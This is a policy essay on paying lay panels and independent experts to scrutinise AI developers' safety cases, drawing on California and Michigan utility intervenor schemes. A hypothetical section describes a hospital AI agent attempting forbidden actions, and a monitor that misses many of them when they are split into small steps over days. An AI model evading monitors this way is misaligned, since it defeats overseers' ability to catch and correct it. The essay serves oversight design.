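A plan for collecting the money already exists. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the people who assess their models. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to switch to assessing another company after a set period.

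They use steam boilers as a comparison. After a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, a group of entrepreneurs founded an inspection association, which became the first of the TÜV bodies that now inspect cars and medical devices. But a boiler inspector only decides whether the boiler passes, and nobody asks the neighbours how much risk they will accept.

The fund would fix a weakness of the new Illinois audits, because a company could no longer replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. However, the fund would pay only the assessors. Civil society groups would have some say in how the non-profit worked but no budget of their own.

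Two other arrangements cover part of the gap. EU law allows public funding for consumer, environmental and trade union organisations that help write European technical standards, which now include standards for AI. This funding pays for work on general rules. In a citizens' assembly, residents drawn by lot study a subject and make recommendations, but the organisers usually choose the experts they hear from, and the assembly has no right to a developer's records. None of these arrangements, nor either of the new state laws in Illinois and California, gives a lay panel money to hire its own experts to examine a particular developer's safety case.

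### How California pays its utilities' critics

Since the 1980s, California has let outsiders claim payment for challenging companies' evidence in cases about electricity, gas, water and telephone services. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides these cases much as a court would. A group that joins a case, called an intervenor, can demand data, question the company's witnesses and call its own experts. If the group makes a "substantial contribution", the company must pay the group's reasonable costs and may recover the money from customers, according to the commission.

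Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Powering Participation*. They work for an environmental group and a non-profit that favour such schemes. The intervenor gives notice within 30 days of the first procedural conference and has to show that taking part would cause it significant financial hardship. It claims its costs within 60 days of the decision. A judge then reviews the record to see which of its arguments helped, and can cut hours from the claim if they duplicated another party's work. The state doesn't limit the total or what one group can receive.

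In a recent case, the electricity company PG&E asked to raise its limits on spending to connect new customers by more than $3 billion over 2025 and 2026. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, spent about 490 hours opposing the request, nearly a fifth of them on data requests and the replies. It argued that PG&E's forecast included 4,660 projects that were unlikely to be ready by the end of 2026. The commission agreed and took $510 million off the limit for that reason alone. In the end it allowed PG&E about $1.5 billion.

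The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026) awarded TURN the full $289,380 it claimed. The decision lists each contribution TURN claimed to have made, with the page where the commission dealt with it, and the commission marks whether the claim is correct. This is better evidence of a reviewer's influence than most of the nuclear schemes produced. It doesn't prove how much customers saved because, as TURN acknowledged, PG&E might never have spent up to the higher limit.

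Smaller groups have done worse. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, based near the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station, argued in 2023 against keeping the station open longer. It called seven experts, one of whom estimated the cost of repairing or replacing a reactor's pressure vessel. In February 2024 it claimed $481,535. In July 2026 the judge in the case proposed paying $179,345, or 37 per cent, subject to a vote by the California Public Utilities Commission (Atamturk, 2026, *Decision Granting Compensation to San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*). The group caused some of the delay by taking until November 2025 to supply financial information that the commission had requested in 2023. Another group in the same case claimed $662,294 and got $319,086, according to the commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility* (2025).

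The California Public Utilities Commission has long been slow to pay intervenors. It has 75 days to decide a claim, but the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013) found that it missed that deadline for 94 per cent of 336 claims. The report covered five years and $25.5 million in awards. The commission's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026), which lists the claims pending on 3 August, still includes one for $403,164 from December 2024. One intervenor took its banker to meet the commissioners to show them the strain that late payment caused.

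A group needs savings or a loan to survive such delays, so large, experienced organisations receive much of the money. The law is meant to encourage "all groups that have a stake" in utility regulation, according to the copy on Public.Law. But The Utility Reform Network (TURN) alone received $24.8 million between 2020 and early 2024, according to a newspaper extract on its website. Awards are even more concentrated in California's separate scheme for insurance cases. Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026) reports that Consumer Watchdog received about $1.4 million, nearly all of the 2025 awards.

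Michigan avoids some of this by awarding grants before the work begins. An independent board of five distributes up to $2.1 million a year from a charge on utilities. Its members can't have recent financial ties to a utility or belong to a group that wants funding. Grantees get up to 85 per cent of the money as they spend it and the rest after a final report. The board credits the grants with very large savings for customers, but those figures need to be read with care, because the table that Westbrook and colleagues reproduce lists the same $124 million saving beside two different groups' grants.

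### An illustrative scheme for AI

The illustrative scheme below combines Michigan's method of payment with safeguards from the nuclear cases. Its numbers are invented unless a source is named.

Large developers pay a levy set as a share of everything they spend on computing. Koivula and Tlaie would base contributions on capital spending, but that could miss a developer that rents its computers. The rate is written into law for five years, so anyone who wants to cut the overseers' budget after an awkward report would have to change the law in public.

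An independent board awards the money under the same conflict-of-interest rules as in Michigan. It pays most of the costs as they arise and the last 15 per cent when the review is finished, whatever its findings.

The lay overseers are a panel of fifteen residents chosen by lot. They serve for two years and are paid for their time. The panel decides which claims to examine and which experts to hire. A small permanent staff finds candidates, keeps the records and explains technical terms. Experts must publish a list of their past employers, and the panel cannot hire anyone who owns shares in an AI company.

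The experts read the full safety case and the test records in a secure room, and can run their own tests on the model. They may take notes and keep them in the room. The developer must answer each written question within ten working days. A regulator rules on any refusal and can issue fines.

At the end, the panel publishes each question, the developer's answer to it and the experts' opinion of that answer. The developer can ask for passages to be removed on security grounds, but the board decides.

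### One disputed claim

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that handles hospital paperwork, such as moving patient records and ordering supplies. In its safety case, the developer claims that a second AI system, the monitor, catches 99 per cent of the agent's attempts to act outside its permitted task. As evidence, the developer cites a test in which it staged 1,000 such attempts and the monitor caught 990.

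A panel member who used to work in hospital billing asks whether the monitor would detect a forbidden action carried out in small steps over several days. She has seen people hide fraud that way. The developer's summary doesn't cover this, so the panel hires two specialists and an engineer to find out.

They discover that all 1,000 attempts were variations on ten single-action scripts, and that the developer had used the same scripts to adjust the monitor. The engineer writes 200 new attempts, 100 as single actions and 100 split into steps. The monitor catches 98 of the single actions but only 70 of the split ones. With so few tests, the true catch rate for split actions is plausibly between about 60 and 78 per cent.

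The developer expects its agent to do 10 million tasks a month and to attempt something forbidden once in every 100,000 tasks, or 100 times a month. At the miss rate claimed in the safety case, the monitor would miss one of those attempts. If every attempt were split into steps, it would miss about 30.

The developer replies that its records show only one attempt in ten is split. At that rate, the monitor would miss about two of the 90 single actions and three of the ten split ones, or about five attempts a month. The specialists accept the arithmetic but ask how the developer counted the split attempts. The developer had used the same monitor, which misses many of them, so split attempts are probably more common than its records show.

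The published report says that both sides now agree the 99 per cent figure applies only to single actions. They still disagree about how often the agent splits a forbidden action. To settle this, the specialists propose that people read a random sample of the agent's complete records for a month. The panel adds that five missed attempts a month would be too many in a system that can alter patient records. The developer disputes this, and the report includes that disagreement too.

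The review takes twelve weeks: two to choose the claim and the experts, four to read the evidence and write tests, two to run them, two for the developer's answers and two for the report.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior specialists | 480 hours in total at $750 | $360,000 |
| Test engineer | 300 hours at $400 | $120,000 |
| Computing | Estimate | $100,000 |
| Secure room and security checks | Estimate | $50,000 |
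| Panel staff | 480 hours at $100 | $48,000 |
| Legal advice | 60 hours at $600 | $36,000 |
| Fifteen panel members | 8 days each at $250 a day | $30,000 |
| Total | | $744,000 |

The specialists' rate is what TURN paid its outside expert in the PG&E case, but people who can test advanced AI may well charge more. The computing cost is the least certain item. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in its investigation, but it had far more records to read.

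The total is about two and a half times TURN's award. A contribution of $10 million a year, the low end of what Koivula and Tlaie expect from one company, would pay for 13 such reviews.

### No host and usually no veto

An AI model has no host municipality. The people it could harm may live anywhere, and many of them never chose to use it. A town with a data centre has to live with the building and its electricity demand, but a dangerous model is no more dangerous there than elsewhere. A panel drawn by lot is a reasonable substitute for a local council, but voters can't remove its members as they can councillors, and the panel has nothing to approve or refuse.

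The comparison with California fails for a related reason. PG&E had to answer TURN because it needed the commission's permission to raise its limits, whereas a US developer generally needs no permission to release a model. A developer's duty to answer the panel would therefore depend entirely on how willing the regulator was to impose fines, and the panel might learn this only after a developer had refused.

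Some public bodies do have a limited veto, because a hospital or council can decline to buy an AI system. A government could start by funding experts for large public buyers, which can also demand data as a condition of the contract, much as Östhammar did before it let SKB investigate the site. A refusal would protect only that buyer's patients or residents, since the developer could still sell the same model to everyone else.

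### Models change faster than repositories

Twelve weeks may be too slow for AI, though it is very quick for nuclear waste, where the Swedish regulator spent nearly seven years on one application. The developer could replace the monitor before the panel had reported on it, and the US government's voluntary vetting allows at most a month before a model's release.

The panel could save time by examining claims that a developer repeats for one model after another. If the company tests every monitor with the same few scripts, a finding about the scripts stays useful when the model changes. Keeping the same experts for several years, as New Mexico's review group did, would also save time because they wouldn't have to relearn the company's systems each time.

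California's practice of paying afterwards would suit AI badly. Westbrook and colleagues report that one frequent intervenor calculated an average wait of 30 months from the start of a case until it was paid. A developer might release several models in that time, or cancel a release halfway through a review. AT&T did something similar in 2011, when it withdrew its bid for T-Mobile before the California commission had reached a decision. It then fought the awards to groups that had taken part, and the dispute was still in court in 2018. Experts who review an AI model need to know that they will be paid even if the model is never released.

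### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

A report on copper corrosion doesn't help anyone attack a repository, but anyone who wants to misuse the hospital agent can learn from the report on it that small steps are harder to detect. If a test measures whether a model can help make a biological weapon, even the list of questions might be dangerous.

Sometimes the panel could wait a few weeks while the developer fixes the problem, then publish. But the lay members could never see some of the evidence. They would have to take their experts' word for it, and the experts might be unable to explain why they were worried. Östhammar's councillors could read most of SKB's reports themselves. A panel on AI would be able to check less for itself, although it would at least have chosen the experts it had to trust.

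The board could reduce this problem by letting the panel send a second specialist, who had not worked on the first review, into the secure room to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether the deleted pages contradict the published summary. The answer would reveal nothing dangerous, and the panel could use it to decide whether to keep asking.

### Few independent experts and no settled method

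Most researchers who can evaluate the most advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press. Independent specialists may have ties to these companies that are hard to see. Koivula and Tlaie mention former employees who hold shares they can't yet sell, and assessors who hope for a job at the company they are assessing.

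A ban on anyone who has worked in the industry would leave the panel almost nobody to hire. TURN's outside expert in the PG&E case had worked at the commission for 22 years, many of them as a judge, and her inside knowledge was a good reason to employ her. A former employee of an AI developer could be just as valuable after selling their shares and spending a year or two away from the company.

In the short run, more money would mostly raise the fees of the same few specialists. Over several years it might increase their number, because specialists can afford to stay independent if they have steady work. Nevada's grants had that effect for geologists and hydrologists who knew Yucca Mountain.

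The lack of an agreed method for assessing AI risk is a harder problem, and money alone won't solve it. Two chemists can disagree about how much sulphide will reach a canister and still agree on how to measure sulphide, and the law sets a dose limit against which their results can be judged. For AI, there is no accepted way to turn test results into a probability of serious harm, and a model may behave differently in a test than it does in use. The specialists in the hospital example could show that the 99 per cent figure was poorly supported, but they could not have shown the panel that the agent was safe.

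The funding rules have to let AI reviewers be paid for questions that turn out to have reassuring answers, because some of their best questions will. Illinois's scheme for utility cases, set up in 2021, at first paid an intervenor only if the state's commission adopted one of its significant recommendations. People interviewed by Westbrook and colleagues said this discouraged groups from raising new or uncertain arguments. By the end of 2025 the fund held more than $6 million, but only seven claims, worth $468,730 in all, had been approved that year. Since June 2026 a group has qualified for payment unless the commission finds its participation immaterial. AI reviewers would need rules at least that lenient.

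### Should a public institute get the money instead?

There are strong reasons for a government to give the whole levy to a public institute. If experts are scarce, it makes sense to put them in one place. An institute can test every developer's models, compare the results and use what it learns from one review in the next. Fewer people would have to see dangerous material. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to demand evidence, which is easier to justify for public officials than for consultants on a twelve-week contract. The $744,000 spent on a single claim about a hospital agent might employ three government specialists for a year. People may also come to trust the institute, as Eurajoki's residents trusted STUK.

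Some critics doubt that officials would be independent enough. The piece in Tech Policy Press argues that a federal review with intelligence staff and strong industry influence would be no better than leaving decisions to company executives. This supports creating a better institute more than it supports lay panels, since a government can set up an institute with its own budget and a right to publish.

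A better reason to fund a panel as well is that officials and lay overseers may ask different questions. An official's job is usually to check whether the evidence meets a standard. In the hospital example, that could mean checking that the monitor caught at least 99 per cent of the staged attempts, which it did. The panel member asked about slow fraud because she had worked in billing. Other members might ask who tells patients when the agent has changed their records. An official could ask these questions too, but doing so may not be part of the job.

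The PG&E case in California offers some evidence that a funded outside group can add to the work of a professional public office. The state's own office for representing utility customers, like TURN, wanted lower spending limits. TURN said that it coordinated with the office but used completely different analysis and recommended different limits. The commission adopted several of TURN's main proposals and paid its claim in full, although it can refuse to pay for duplicated work. However, the case concerned electricity forecasts, which are easier to check than claims about AI, and TURN's lawyers are not lay people. In Illinois, Westbrook and colleagues report, community leaders have testified about disconnections and unpaid bills, which is closer to what a lay panel would contribute.

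If there isn't enough money for both, the institute should come first, because a panel can do little with its questions if nobody can test a model. An institute would also make a panel much cheaper, because the panel could send it questions and the institute would have to run the tests or explain in writing why it had not. The panel would then need one specialist of its own to read the replies, perhaps for 100 hours, at a cost of $75,000. It would need the full $744,000 only when it had reason to doubt the institute's tests.
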